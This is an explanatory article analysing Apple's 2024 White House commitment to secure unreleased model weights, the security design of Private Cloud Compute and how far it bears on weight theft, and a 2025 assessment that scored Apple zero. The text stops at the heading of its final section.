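# Apple's White House pledge to secure unreleased model weights

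## What Apple promised in July 2024 and which models it covers

In July 2024 Apple joined the White House voluntary AI commitments, a list of eight promises on safety, security and public trust that the Biden administration had first agreed with leading AI companies a year earlier. In the third promise, the weight pledge, companies commit to protecting the weights of their unreleased models from theft by outside attackers and by their own staff. Apple has published a great deal about Private Cloud Compute, the server system that handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the user's device, but it built that system to protect user data. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) found no public evidence that Apple was keeping the weight pledge and scored the company 0 out of 3.

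Model weights are the numbers that a model adjusts during training and that help determine how it turns inputs into outputs. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines them in much the same way (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In a September 2023 fact sheet, the White House called weights "the most essential part of an AI system". A large model has billions of them, while the code that runs it is short by comparison and much of it is public. The weights hold the results of what the developer spent on computing time, data and staff, but they are stored in files that can be copied. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer, who can't monitor how it is used or withdraw it. Safety training offers limited protection, because someone with the weights can train the model further to remove its refusals.

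The files are hard to guard partly because engineers have to work with them every day to train, test and adapt models. A developer therefore faces an insider threat (the risk that someone with authorised access, such as an employee or contractor, steals or leaks the files) as well as the threat from hackers.

### The signing

Apple was the sixteenth company to sign the commitments, and it signed alone. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, and eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, signed that September. The White House announced Apple's signature in one sentence of *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), a fact sheet it published on 26 July. The rest of the fact sheet covers federal agencies' progress under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.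 In Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House's AI commitments*, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, called the signature "a natural outgrowth" of the AI products Apple had presented in June.

Apple seems to have said nothing publicly about the pledge. The news reports in FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*, Broadband Breakfast's *Apple Joins White House AI Security Commitment* (2024) and The Washington Times (2024) rely on the government's account and quote nobody from the company. Wang and colleagues later found eight signatories that had released material about the commitments or discussed their conduct under them, and Apple was not among them. Model theft was already a known concern when Apple signed. FedScoop reported that the government's AI Safety Institute released draft guidelines for developers that same day, which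 included managing the risk of model theft.

### The wording of the weight pledge

Without a statement from Apple, the content of its promise has to come from government documents. The White House published two versions of the commitments in 2023, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* in July and *Voluntary AI Commitments* in September. The weight pledge has the same wording in both. Under its heading, companies promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", and three sentences of detail follow.

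Under the pledge, companies will treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business". This means a company has to guard its weights about as well as its other most valuable secrets, but it doesn't set an absolute level of security. Because Apple is known for being careful about unreleased products, the standard is fairly high in its case.

The pledge limits access to the weights to people "whose job function requires it". Most staff who use a model do not need this access. Someone testing a chatbot, for example, can send it prompts without being able to copy the weights. The White House set no limit on how many people can have access and no procedure for approving them, so a company could claim to comply whether it gave access to a dozen people or several hundred.

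The pledge also includes a "robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protections for the company's most valuable trade secrets. Such a program addresses misuse by people with legitimate access, which access limits don't stop. It would presumably involve recording who opens or moves the weights and investigating unusual copying, though the White House did not specify any of this.

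Finally, companies must store and work with the weights somewhere "appropriately secure" to reduce the risk of unauthorized release. An encrypted archive would be enough for storage, but the requirement also covers work for which a developer loads the weights into memory, including further training, testing, and inference (running the trained model to answer requests).

Wang and colleagues object that the commitments lack criteria that could settle whether a company has done enough, and the use of words like "robust" and "appropriately" supports their objection. They also point out that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything. Apple could therefore fulfill the entire weight pledge without telling anyone.

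### Which models fall in scope

The pledge applies only to "models in scope", which its two versions define differently. In July 2023 the White House limited the scope to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as that frontier. In September it changed the comparison to the "current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". It gave no reason, but several of the companies joining in September were far behind the frontier, and the July wording would have required little of them.

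The public record does not show which version Apple signed. The White House announced in 2024 that Apple had signed "the voluntary commitments", and described these as the ones that 15 companies had made the year before, which covers both rounds. The September text is the better guess, since it was newer and suits a company that came late to generative AI. Wang and colleagues also leave the question open, and cite both versions to justify scoring each company on its flagship model.

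How much the July text binds Apple depends largely on the word "current". If it means current at any given moment, the pledge applies only while Apple is building a model stronger than anything on the market, which it was not doing in 2024. If it means current in July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4 as it was then. Many models have passed that level since, and Apple's newer server models may well be among them.

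The September text sets the threshold at Apple's own best model, so the pledge can apply however far Apple trails its rivals. If the threshold rises as Apple's models improve, the pledge covers a new model during development but stops covering it once it becomes Apple's most advanced, because no model is more powerful than itself. A flagship model would then lose protection at about the time it became most worth stealing. If the threshold stays where it was when Apple signed, the pledge covers every stronger successor and continues to cover it. The White House probably intended something closer to this fixed threshold, but did not specify it.

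Wang and colleagues avoided the puzzle by scoring the models Apple already had. They treated the Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models as its flagship at the end of 2024 and acknowledged that other models might also be in scope. On a strict reading of the September text, the flagship models may only set the threshold that a covered model must exceed. That reading is a weak excuse for Apple's silence, since a company that secures its next model properly would be unlikely to leave its current one unguarded.

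The pledge covers a model's weights only if the model is in scope and the weights are unreleased. Some of Apple's models run on the user's own device, and their weights ship with the software. Apple still owns those weights, but on any ordinary reading it has released them, and a rule limiting access to people whose jobs require it makes no sense for copies on customers' devices. Before the weights ship, they are unreleased, but a small model designed for a phone would be in scope only if it were more powerful overall than Apple's best model, which is presumably a larger one on its servers. The pledge may therefore do almost nothing to protect on-device weights.

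The pledge does more for the weights that Apple keeps on its servers. It is about unreleased weights, and Apple has not given these to anyone, even though customers use the models. The September 2023 fact sheet supports counting them as unreleased. In it, the White House wrote that companies agreed to release weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks, which would be odd wording if offering a model as a service already counted as releasing its weights. The larger models behind Apple Intelligence should therefore be covered, subject to the uncertainty about the pledge's threshold.

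The pledge most clearly covers a model still in development that will outperform Apple's current best. The September text includes such a model wherever the threshold is set, and nobody outside Apple should have its weights. Insiders also matter most here, because researchers and engineers handle the weights directly, on training and testing machines that may differ from the servers that answer users' requests.

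### Whether the pledge still stands

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments. The order instructed federal agencies, whereas the commitments are promises by companies, and the first 15 companies made theirs before the order existed.

In both versions of the commitments, companies intend them to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly described them in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) as a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules. The clause does not specify whose regulations count, or whether they must apply to a particular company before its promise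 lapses.

SB 53 is a strong American candidate. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Under the text in AGORA, a "large frontier developer" must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Like the pledge, this covers both hackers and staff. The law is less detailed than the pledge, since it does not prescribe access limits or an insider threat programme, but it is stricter in requiring the developer to publish its approach and follow it. A developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets or its own security, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those same concerns allow,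 and keep the full version for five years. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one of these only if it results in death or bodily injury.

It is unclear whether the law applies to Apple. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Apple's revenue is hundreds of times the required amount, but the company does not appear to have published a computing total for its models. The law firm Kilpatrick (2025) reported analysts' estimates that only a small number of models had reached the computing threshold by 2025, and a projection from the research group Epoch AI that around ten would by 2026. Apple's models of that period were probably below it. Those figures are now about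 a year old, and training runs have kept growing.

SB 53 would also be harder to apply if Apple built on another company's model. The law counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so an adapted version of a very large model could itself be a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that developer has used or intends to use, which seems to leave out a company that only adapts a model someone else trained.

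If Apple is below SB 53's threshold, the law does not regulate its weights, and Apple's promise should continue under the pledge's own terms. If Apple is above the threshold, the law has arguably replaced the promise, and it requires Apple to publish more about weight security than the White House ever asked it to.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, is presumed to pose such a risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply, including how they should protect weights. Apple was not among the signatories that the European Commission listed in August 2025, but companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act if their models qualify.

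## How Private Cloud Compute protects user data

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in June 2024, the month before it signed the White House commitments, to run models too large for a phone while keeping the privacy of running them on the phone. *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system, explains why Apple could not use its usual solution, end-to-end encryption. Apple's servers can relay iMessages without decrypting them, but a language model needs the unencrypted text of a request to answer it. A server must therefore hold the user's prompt and personal data in readable form at some point, and Apple aimed to prevent anyone, including its own staff, from seeing them there.

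Ordinary cloud services protect user data mostly through policy. The provider promises not to log prompts and restricts which administrators can reach the servers. Apple's engineers object that outsiders can't check such a promise, and that a software update or a hurried debugging session can break it by accident. During an outage, administrators often have very broad access, and one who backs up a failing server may copy user data. Criminals steal administrators' passwords to get the same access.

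### The five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the system. The first, stateless computation, means that PCC uses personal data only to answer the request it came with and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs. The second, enforceable guarantees, means that the technology itself should make a breach impossible, so the guarantees can't depend on equipment whose behaviour is hard to analyse, such as the load balancers that distribute requests among servers. The third, no privileged runtime access, rules out any interface through which Apple's staff could bypass the protections, even in an emergency.

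Non-targetability is meant to limit the damage when an attack partly succeeds. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access to a server might extract the data it is processing. That attacker should still be unable to steer a chosen person's requests to the compromised server. Targeting a particular user should require attacking the whole system, which Apple would be more likely to notice.

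The last requirement is verifiable transparency, which means outside researchers must be able to test Apple's guarantees and confirm that the servers run the same software they inspected. Willison (2024), a software developer, found this and the technical enforcement the most impressive parts of the design because they address the risk that a later code change could undo the system's privacy protections after experts have audited it.

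### A request from phone to server

When a request is too demanding for the model on an iPhone, the phone prepares a package that contains the prompt and specifies which model and inference settings to use. Before sending it, the phone has to establish which PCC nodes (the individual servers) it can trust. A load balancer proposes a small set of nodes that are probably free, and the phone checks that each has a valid certificate and an attestation. Apple issues the certificate for the node's cryptographic keys after inspecting the hardware. The attestation is a cryptographic proof of which software the node is running.

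An attestation contains measurements, short values computed from the node's code that change if the code changes. The phone compares them with the transparency log, a public, append-only record of the software versions that PCC nodes may run. It does not send data to a node whose software is not listed. Apple could still add a harmful version to the log, but removing the entry later would be detectable.

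The phone then encrypts the request so that only the nodes it has checked can decrypt it. The load balancers and other equipment along the way don't have the keys. Because the phone encrypts each request for only a few nodes instead of the whole service, an attacker who takes over one node can decrypt only a small share of requests.

Traffic reaches Apple through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address. Instead of logging in, the phone attaches a single-use credential based on blind signatures, a technique in which the issuer signs a token without seeing it. Apple can tell that the credential is valid but not whom it belongs to. The load balancer receives only enough information to find a node with the right model. An attacker would have to control both the relay and the load balancer to steer requests by IP address. Apple also designed the load balancer so that auditors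 could check its choices for statistical signs of bias.

Once the request arrives, the node decrypts it, runs the model, returns the response and deletes the user's data.

### How the nodes enforce the rules

The original PCC nodes use Apple's own chips and a reduced version of the iPhone and Mac operating systems. Secure Boot ensures that a node starts only with software Apple has approved. While the node is running, code signing limits it to programs on a list that Apple has signed for that node, and nobody can add to the list before the next restart. The attestation depends on this limit, because otherwise a node could start with approved software, prove that to the phone, and then load something else.

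The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips, prevents anyone from copying the keys that decrypt requests. An attacker who copied a key could decrypt intercepted requests on a machine without PCC's safeguards.

The software that runs the model deletes a request's data when the request is finished, and the node periodically recycles the memory areas that software used in case any data remains. Files on the node's data volume could otherwise survive a restart, so the Secure Enclave creates new random encryption keys for that volume at every reboot and doesn't save the old ones, which makes the earlier files unreadable.

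Apple left out debugging tools, general-purpose logging and the remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in to a server and run commands. Only records whose content and format Apple has specified in advance can leave a node, after several layers of review. This must make faults harder to diagnose, but it also means that a staff member with a stolen or misused password has no obvious way to browse requests.

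Each node must pass physical checks before it receives the certificate that phones check for. Apple takes high-resolution images of the node's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams inspect it again while an outside observer monitors the process.

### What outsiders can check

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates came out earlier. Phones may therefore send data to software that no outsider has yet been able to examine. The log limits the harm because researchers can later confirm that the published image matches the version that was running.

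In October 2024 Apple opened its Virtual Research Environment to everyone (MacRumors, *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities*, 2024). The environment runs PCC's node software in a virtual machine on a Mac. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use it to check the log for consistency, send requests to demonstration models, and modify the software to see how it behaves. Apple also published source code for some security-critical parts, including code for creating and checking attestations and for filtering logs.

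A simulation on a Mac can't show whether a server in a data centre is genuine. Users rely on Apple's certificates for that, which critics see as the main weakness. In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits praised the non-targetability design but warned that attestation gives users limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that proposes a similar system on widely available hardware, describes PCC as the state of the art but similarly objects that Apple both operates the service and supplies the root of trust, the component that all the other checks depend on. In principle, Apple could certify a fake node that reports approved software while running something else, and the published software would still look sound.

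Apple commissioned an independent audit of how it provisions PCC nodes, continues to verify them and protects the information inside them. The resulting SOC 3 reports, a standard type of public audit report, come out every quarter and cover the preceding 12 months. Apple had published four by July 2026, the first for the year ending in July 2025. The auditor tests whether Apple's controls worked as intended during the period, which makes a fake node less likely but does not let a user rule one out. The auditor offers no opinion on Apple's AI services themselves.

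Apple pays researchers who find flaws in Private Cloud Compute. The top reward is $1 million, for a remote attack that lets someone run any code with any system permissions. Apple pays up to $250,000 for a way to get at request data remotely, from outside the protected nodes, or up to $150,000 if the attacker needs a privileged position on the network. The maximum is $100,000 for running code that the attestation doesn't cover and $50,000 for accidental disclosure through a configuration error.

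Belfiore (2026) reported in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private Cloud Compute* that Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, had received a $150,000 reward for hacking Private Cloud Compute. Selmanaj exploited a faulty check during a server's start-up to write files with the highest system privileges, then diverted data connected with users' AI requests to his own machine.

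This is probably the flaw recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), a May 2026 entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A mistake in handling file paths could let an attacker in a privileged network position leak sensitive information, which fits both Selmanaj's method and the size of the reward. Apple fixed it in a new PCC release, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation. Checking the attestation would not have protected anyone, because the flaw was in approved software and an attestation identifies the code on a node but can't show that it is free of mistakes. Apple opened the system to researchers so that they could find such mistakes.

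### The move to Google Cloud

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in data centres Apple controlled. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explained that the company had built its next generation of models with technology from Google's Gemini family and would use Google's servers for the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which a model operates software tools.

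Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect outside Apple, gave a less flattering explanation in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). He argued that Apple depended on Google's models and computing capacity and had to find a way to use them without damaging its reputation for privacy. Apple's account doesn't really contradict this. The business need may explain why Apple went to Google, but it has little bearing on whether the protections work. Apple still runs PCC on its own chips alongside the new servers.

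The new nodes combine NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. They use confidential computing, in which hardware isolates data in use from the machine's operator. On Google's side, Intel's technology isolates the virtual machine doing the work, NVIDIA's extends that protection to the graphics processor, and the Titan chip helps verify the hardware and the start-up process (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). NVIDIA says its system also encrypts data moving between components and lets software check the state of the platform before sending it anything sensitive.

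Apple did not think this was enough, because someone who controls the host computer may still be able to learn about protected data through side channels, such as the timing of operations. Apple therefore applies its transparency and access rules to all the software on the machine, including the firmware and host operating system that a cloud provider would normally keep private. Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the host software so outsiders could inspect it.

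Apple requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, to back the attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised. An attacker who has broken only Intel's protections, for instance, should not be able to produce a convincing attestation. Apple also keeps its own append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet to guard against supply-chain tampering.

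This partly answers Trail of Bits' complaint, since Apple no longer makes all the hardware used to verify a node. Users still have to trust Apple, which controls the PCC software and decides which versions its devices will accept. The complaint also still applies to nodes that run on Apple's own chips.

Apple kept the five requirements unchanged. It promised to publish all the software for the Google nodes, provide research tools and give researchers access to live nodes through its bounty program. At an industry conference later in June, Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, emphasised that Apple had refused to lower its standards for the move, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). But Apple had also written that the Google system would gain its full protections gradually over a summer preview period. Apple did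 not list which protections would come later, and some early requests presumably ran with fewer safeguards.

Sandhu also asked in InfoQ what would happen if a government ordered Google to hand over data. If PCC works as described, Google has no readable requests to hand over. A government would have to make the company tamper with the system, and the attestations and hardware ledger should make that difficult to hide. No public case has tested this.

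Apple said it would cover the Google system in an update to the PCC Security Guide, its detailed technical manual, later in 2026. The guide changed on 7 July, according to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms and policies. The new front page lists many more topics, though some may already have been in the guide. No chapter listed in ConductAtlas's record is named after Google Cloud. The page had a small edit in August and had not changed again when ConductAtlas last captured it on 21 October.

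Two of the listed topics complicate the request path of 2024. Under "transitive trust", nodes check the attestations of other nodes on behalf of the user's device, so the device does not have to check every machine that handles its data. The other topic is an agent for longer conversations that keeps "bounded cross-request state". Some information apparently carries over between requests within a session, whereas in 2024 Apple promised to keep no user data after returning a response.

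## What Private Cloud Compute shows about the security of model weights

Private Cloud Compute protects a user's prompt and personal data from other parties, including Apple. The pledge instead concerns Apple's own unreleased model weights, which the company has to guard against hackers and its own staff.

Keeping user data secret and keeping model weights secret are overlapping problems because a server needs both the prompt and the weights in readable form to produce an answer. But *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats them as independent goals. A system can achieve either without the other, and each needs its own design because prompts and weights reach the server by different routes. For example, a company could delete every prompt within seconds and still keep its weights on a shared drive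 where half its engineers could copy them.

Outside work on PCC has mostly looked at how it protects users' privacy. *OpenPcc* compares it with five other designs on seven properties, including encryption of requests, deletion of data and user anonymity, but not the secrecy of weights. In 2026 Apple proposed its own scale for private AI services, from Level 0 for ordinary clouds that rely on policy to Level 3 for systems that also resist side-channel attacks and tampering in the hardware supply chain. The protections that Converge Digest lists for the four levels don't include the secrecy of weights either.

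PCC therefore can't show that Apple keeps the whole pledge. It is most relevant to the clause about storing and working with weights somewhere "appropriately secure", because a PCC node is one of the places where Apple works with them.

### Copying weights from a PCC node

To steal the weights on a node, a thief has to read them and then copy the large files off the node. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes.

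PCC's safeguards obstruct both steps. Code signing should stop an attacker from installing a program that copies the files, and without a remote shell an administrator can't log in and copy them by hand. Only logs in a format Apple approved in advance can leave a node, so they are a poor way to smuggle out hundreds of gigabytes. Anyone who opens the server to reach its storage has to get past the tamper switch. These safeguards protect weights in much the same way as prompts, so Apple deserves some credit for them under the pledge.

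The extension to Google Cloud adds to this case. Google's staff run the buildings and the host machines, but confidential computing isolates the memory of the whole virtual machine, including any weights loaded into it. It should therefore be hard for a Google administrator to copy Apple's weights from a running node. But Apple describes only the benefit to users. For example, its rule about two roots of trust applies to components that an attacker could use to "exfiltrate user data".

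Other parts of PCC don't protect weights. A node deletes a user's data after each request, but it has to keep the weights for the next one. Non-targetability limits how many users a compromised node can expose, but any node that runs a model needs its weights. Breaking into one node could therefore be enough to steal the entire model, unless Apple splits it across several machines. Apple accepts the risk that a skilled attacker extracts data from a working node. That risk is tolerable when the attacker would get a few people's prompts, but much less so when the attacker would get the model.

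Drinor Selmanaj exploited a flaw in PCC's software that gave him such high system privileges that he could perhaps have reached the model files too, though the public accounts mention only data connected with users' requests. The reward categories that Apple published in 2024 don't include stealing weights, but a researcher who managed it might still be paid. Apple considers any problem with a significant impact on PCC for a reward, and it offers its top reward for running arbitrary code, which is one likely route to the weights.

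A competitor can imitate a model without access to its files by sending it many prompts and training another model on the answers. PCC's privacy may make this harder to detect. Developers usually look for it by monitoring the prompts each account sends, but Apple designed PCC so that it can't do this. It relies instead on limiting how many single-use tokens each device can obtain. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found this limit somewhat loose, because they could use the same token two to five times and use tokens taken from one Mac on another. The pledge probably doesn't cover this kind of copying, since the imitation doesn't contain Apple's weights.

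The same experiments show that a running system can differ from its published design. Apple's public source code checks the signature on a longer-lived credential that accompanies each request, but Dittmar and colleagues found that the live servers accepted the credential even after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros. They could test this because they controlled their own devices and could send altered credentials. Outsiders have no comparable way to test how Apple stores its weights.

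### Integrity and secrecy

Apple's 2024 post has one sentence about protecting the model files themselves. In it, Apple says "all code and model assets" have the same integrity protection as the Signed System Volume, a macOS security feature. That feature computes a hash for every file on the volume, much like the measurements in an attestation, and combines the hashes into a single value that Apple signs. If someone alters a file, its hash no longer matches and the machine will not use it.

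For a language model, this should stop an attacker from replacing the weights with a version that gives manipulated answers, which would be dangerous even on a node running genuine software. But every hash would still match if a thief copied all the weights, because copying a file doesn't alter it. The pledge is about unauthorised release, so it needs confidentiality, which means preventing people from reading the files. California's SB 53 addresses both tampering and theft in its rules for large developers.

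Apple doesn't publish its production weights. It promised to release the operating system, applications and other executable code of every PCC version, but that promise doesn't cover models. Researchers who use its virtual environment get what Apple calls "demonstration models", and Dittmar and colleagues describe the models behind PCC as not openly accessible. Apple had to separate its secret weights from software that anyone can download, so it must have given some thought to where the weights are stored and how they reach the nodes.

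Apple doesn't say in its posts about PCC whether the weights are encrypted on a node's storage, who holds the keys if they are, or how the weights are delivered. The PCC Security Guide is the most likely place to find answers. Its front page, as ConductAtlas recorded it in 2026, lists a chapter on "cloud-distributed assets" that nodes use between restarts, and an appendix on the packages that deliver applications to them. Either might describe how weights are delivered. Several of the listed topics are explicitly about user data, but none is about keeping a model secret.

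### The weights outside the nodes

A PCC node runs a finished model, whose weights have already been through training, storage, testing and delivery. A thief can try to copy them at any of these stages.

Apple trained its first server model outside PCC, on 8,192 of Google's TPUs (AI chips), which it used through Google's cloud service, according to its 2024 technical report on the Apple Intelligence models. Apple's weights were therefore on another company's hardware about two years before PCC expanded to Google Cloud. This is common practice and doesn't mean that Google's staff could read them, but the protection of those weights depended on whatever Apple and Google arranged for training. When Apple announced its newer, Gemini-based models, it didn't say where it had trained them or who at either company can access the weights.

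During training, developers regularly save the weights in files called checkpoints so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A long run can produce many checkpoints, and the late ones may be nearly as good as the finished model. They are attractive to a thief because they sit in ordinary storage and can be copied without breaking into a running server.

Testing and refining a model require less restricted access, because researchers load the weights, run experimental code, inspect the model's internal values and train new versions. PCC's rules forbid most of this, so Apple presumably does the work on other machines with looser rules.

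The finished weights then have to be moved to the data centres. The integrity check should catch any change made on the way, but it can't detect whether someone kept a copy.

PCC thus covers inference and perhaps the end of delivery. The pledge most clearly applies to models still in development, which may not reach a PCC node until shortly before their release, so PCC is an awkward fit. A thief also needs only one copy of the weights and can look for the least protected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise warn that insecure backups of the weights could defeat their own design, which covers only inference.

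### A design that keeps weights secret

The white paper describes how a company can use confidential computing to protect a model as well as its users. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the server. The decryption key stays in a separate key management system. When the server starts, its protected environment, or enclave, sends the key system an attestation of the software it is running, along with a new public key. The key system checks the attestation and, if the software is on its approved list, encrypts the decryption key so that only that enclave can read it. The enclave then decrypts the weights in its isolated memory, so anyone who copies the files from storage gets only encrypted data.

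PCC instead uses attestation to decide whether a user's phone should send a prompt. Suppose a corrupt engineer got Apple's signature on a version of the software that exports weights. Phones wouldn't send it any data until Apple added that version to the public log. But the engineer could steal the weights without any phone connecting, as long as a node running that software could load the model. In the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the key system wouldn't unlock the weights for unapproved software. Apple has the parts to build such a check and may have done so, but its posts describe only the check that protects users.

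Other companies do advertise protection for weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its confidential computing documentation, lists the theft of unencrypted weights from a server's storage among the threats it addresses. NVIDIA also aims to stop support staff and administrators from using their normal access to see the weights or the keys that decrypt them. In the setup described in its *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, weights stay encrypted until they are inside the protected environment. NVIDIA acknowledges that this won't help if the inference software has a vulnerability or its supplier has made it malicious.

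The online essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that systems like PCC can improve the security of powerful models as well as users' privacy. Its argument relies on encrypting the weights so that only the private cloud can decrypt them, a mechanism Apple hasn't described.

If the developer keeps the decryption key in an ordinary cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can change the access rules and decrypt everything. The developer can instead run its own key system, which is difficult to build securely, or create and keep the key inside the protected environment. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research organisation RAND effectively requires the last option for its two highest security levels. Those levels are for models dangerous enough to attract attacks from the most capable states. The pledge doesn't mention RAND's levels,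 and Apple could keep its promise with something simpler.

### Access limits and insider threats

PCC is little evidence of whether Apple will keep its promise to limit access to people whose jobs require it. It shows that Apple is willing to give up convenient tools so that its operations staff can't see users' data, and a company willing to do that may well be strict about weights. But the researchers and engineers who train the models are a different group from the staff who run the service, and they need much closer access to the weights. Apple hasn't said how many people have that access or who approves it.

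The independent audit doesn't fill this gap, because Apple commissioned it to examine how nodes are prepared for service, not who can access training clusters or stored checkpoints.

The insiders who pose the greatest risk may be those who can approve software or issue certificates. *OpenPcc* points out that if an insider at Apple compromises the hardware root of trust, outsiders cannot confirm that anything else would contain the damage. The paper focuses on prompts, but the same insider could also threaten the weights on a node.

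The pledge also requires a program to detect insider threats, whereas PCC relies mainly on prevention. Detection depends on records of who did what, and PCC keeps few records so that they can't expose users. Detecting insiders is still compatible with protecting users' privacy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key that decrypts the weights, which would reveal suspicious access without recording any prompts. They also suggest keeping the key system offline except when a server needs it, at least for particularly risky models. Apple doesn't mention anything similar in its posts.

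Court records show more about how Apple watches its staff, which is relevant because the pledge asks a company to protect weights in line with its most valuable trade secrets. In July 2018 the US government charged Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's secret self-driving car project, with stealing trade secrets. According to the criminal complaint, Apple had told only about 5,000 of its 135,000 employees about the project, and about 2,700 of those could use its databases. An employee needed a business reason and a sponsor to get access.

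Zhang came back from family leave in April 2018 and told his supervisor he was resigning to work for XMotors, a Chinese electric car company. The supervisor found him evasive and called in Apple's security staff, who cut off his network access and reviewed his activity. They found that his searches and downloads had surged in the days before he resigned, and that cameras had recorded him entering the project's labs during his leave and carrying equipment out. Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022.

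Apple restricted access to this project, kept detailed logs and could investigate quickly. But the surge in downloads doesn't seem to have triggered an investigation by itself. Apple investigated after a suspicious conversation, and by then Zhang had already taken the material. Such a delay would be a serious weakness in protecting weights, because a thief who has copied them can run the model immediately.

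Apple may also have improved its monitoring since 2018, and it may guard model weights more closely than the circuit designs in this case, which thousands of engineers shared. The complaint makes it plausible that Apple had an insider threat program like the one the pledge describes, but it can't show that the program covered model weights in 2024 or later.

### The timing

Apple announced PCC on 10 June 2024, 46 days before the White House announced that Apple had signed the pledge. Trail of Bits had published its review of the design by 14 June. A system like this takes years to develop, so Apple can't have built it in response.

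That PCC came before the pledge matters only if the question is whether the pledge changed Apple's behaviour. The pledge doesn't require new measures, so a company that already protected its weights well could sign it without changing anything. If PCC had been designed to keep weights secret, it could have counted as evidence that Apple was keeping its promise, despite its earlier date.

Some of the work on PCC came after the signing. The first audit report, Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025), covers a period that began on 31 July 2024, five days after the White House announcement. Apple released the public research tools in October. But it had already promised in June to open the system to outside researchers, and it didn't mention the White House commitments in its posts releasing the tools and announcing the move to Google Cloud.

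## Apple's score on weight security in the 2025 assessment

Wang and colleagues posted their assessment in August 2025 and revised it in September. They examined whether the 16 signatories' own public documents showed that the companies were keeping their White House commitments. Apple scored zero on weight security and had the lowest total score of the 16. The researchers did not inspect any company's security systems, so a zero means only that they found too little published evidence to award a point.

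### How the scoring worked

Because the commitments are loosely worded, Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each corresponding to a passage in the White House text. A company got 1 if its published material showed that it had fulfilled that part of the commitments, and 0 otherwise. A zero can mean that the researchers found nothing relevant, or that they found something and judged it insufficient. Apple's three zeros on weight security include both kinds.

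The team began with each company's main documents, such as technical reports, blog posts, bug bounty pages and safety policies. They then used a script to search Perplexity, an AI search engine, for anything each company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and read the pages it linked to. They ignored anything published after 31 December 2024. They also excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, because they wanted companies to control their own scores by deciding what to publish. Under that rule, the court records about Apple's car project could not have helped its score on insider threats.

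Two of the paper's four authors independently scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving a source and a quotation for each of the 480 scores. They initially agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which the paper calls substantial agreement, and the whole team discussed the rest. The agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds because about half the final scores were 1s, so two people guessing in those proportions would agree about half the time.

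The team blamed the scorers' disagreements mainly on the vague commitments and on how much detail companies published. It wrote its detailed criteria during the scoring, partly in response to those disagreements. The published tables contain only final scores, so they don't show whether the two scorers initially disagreed about Apple's weight security.

### Apple's results

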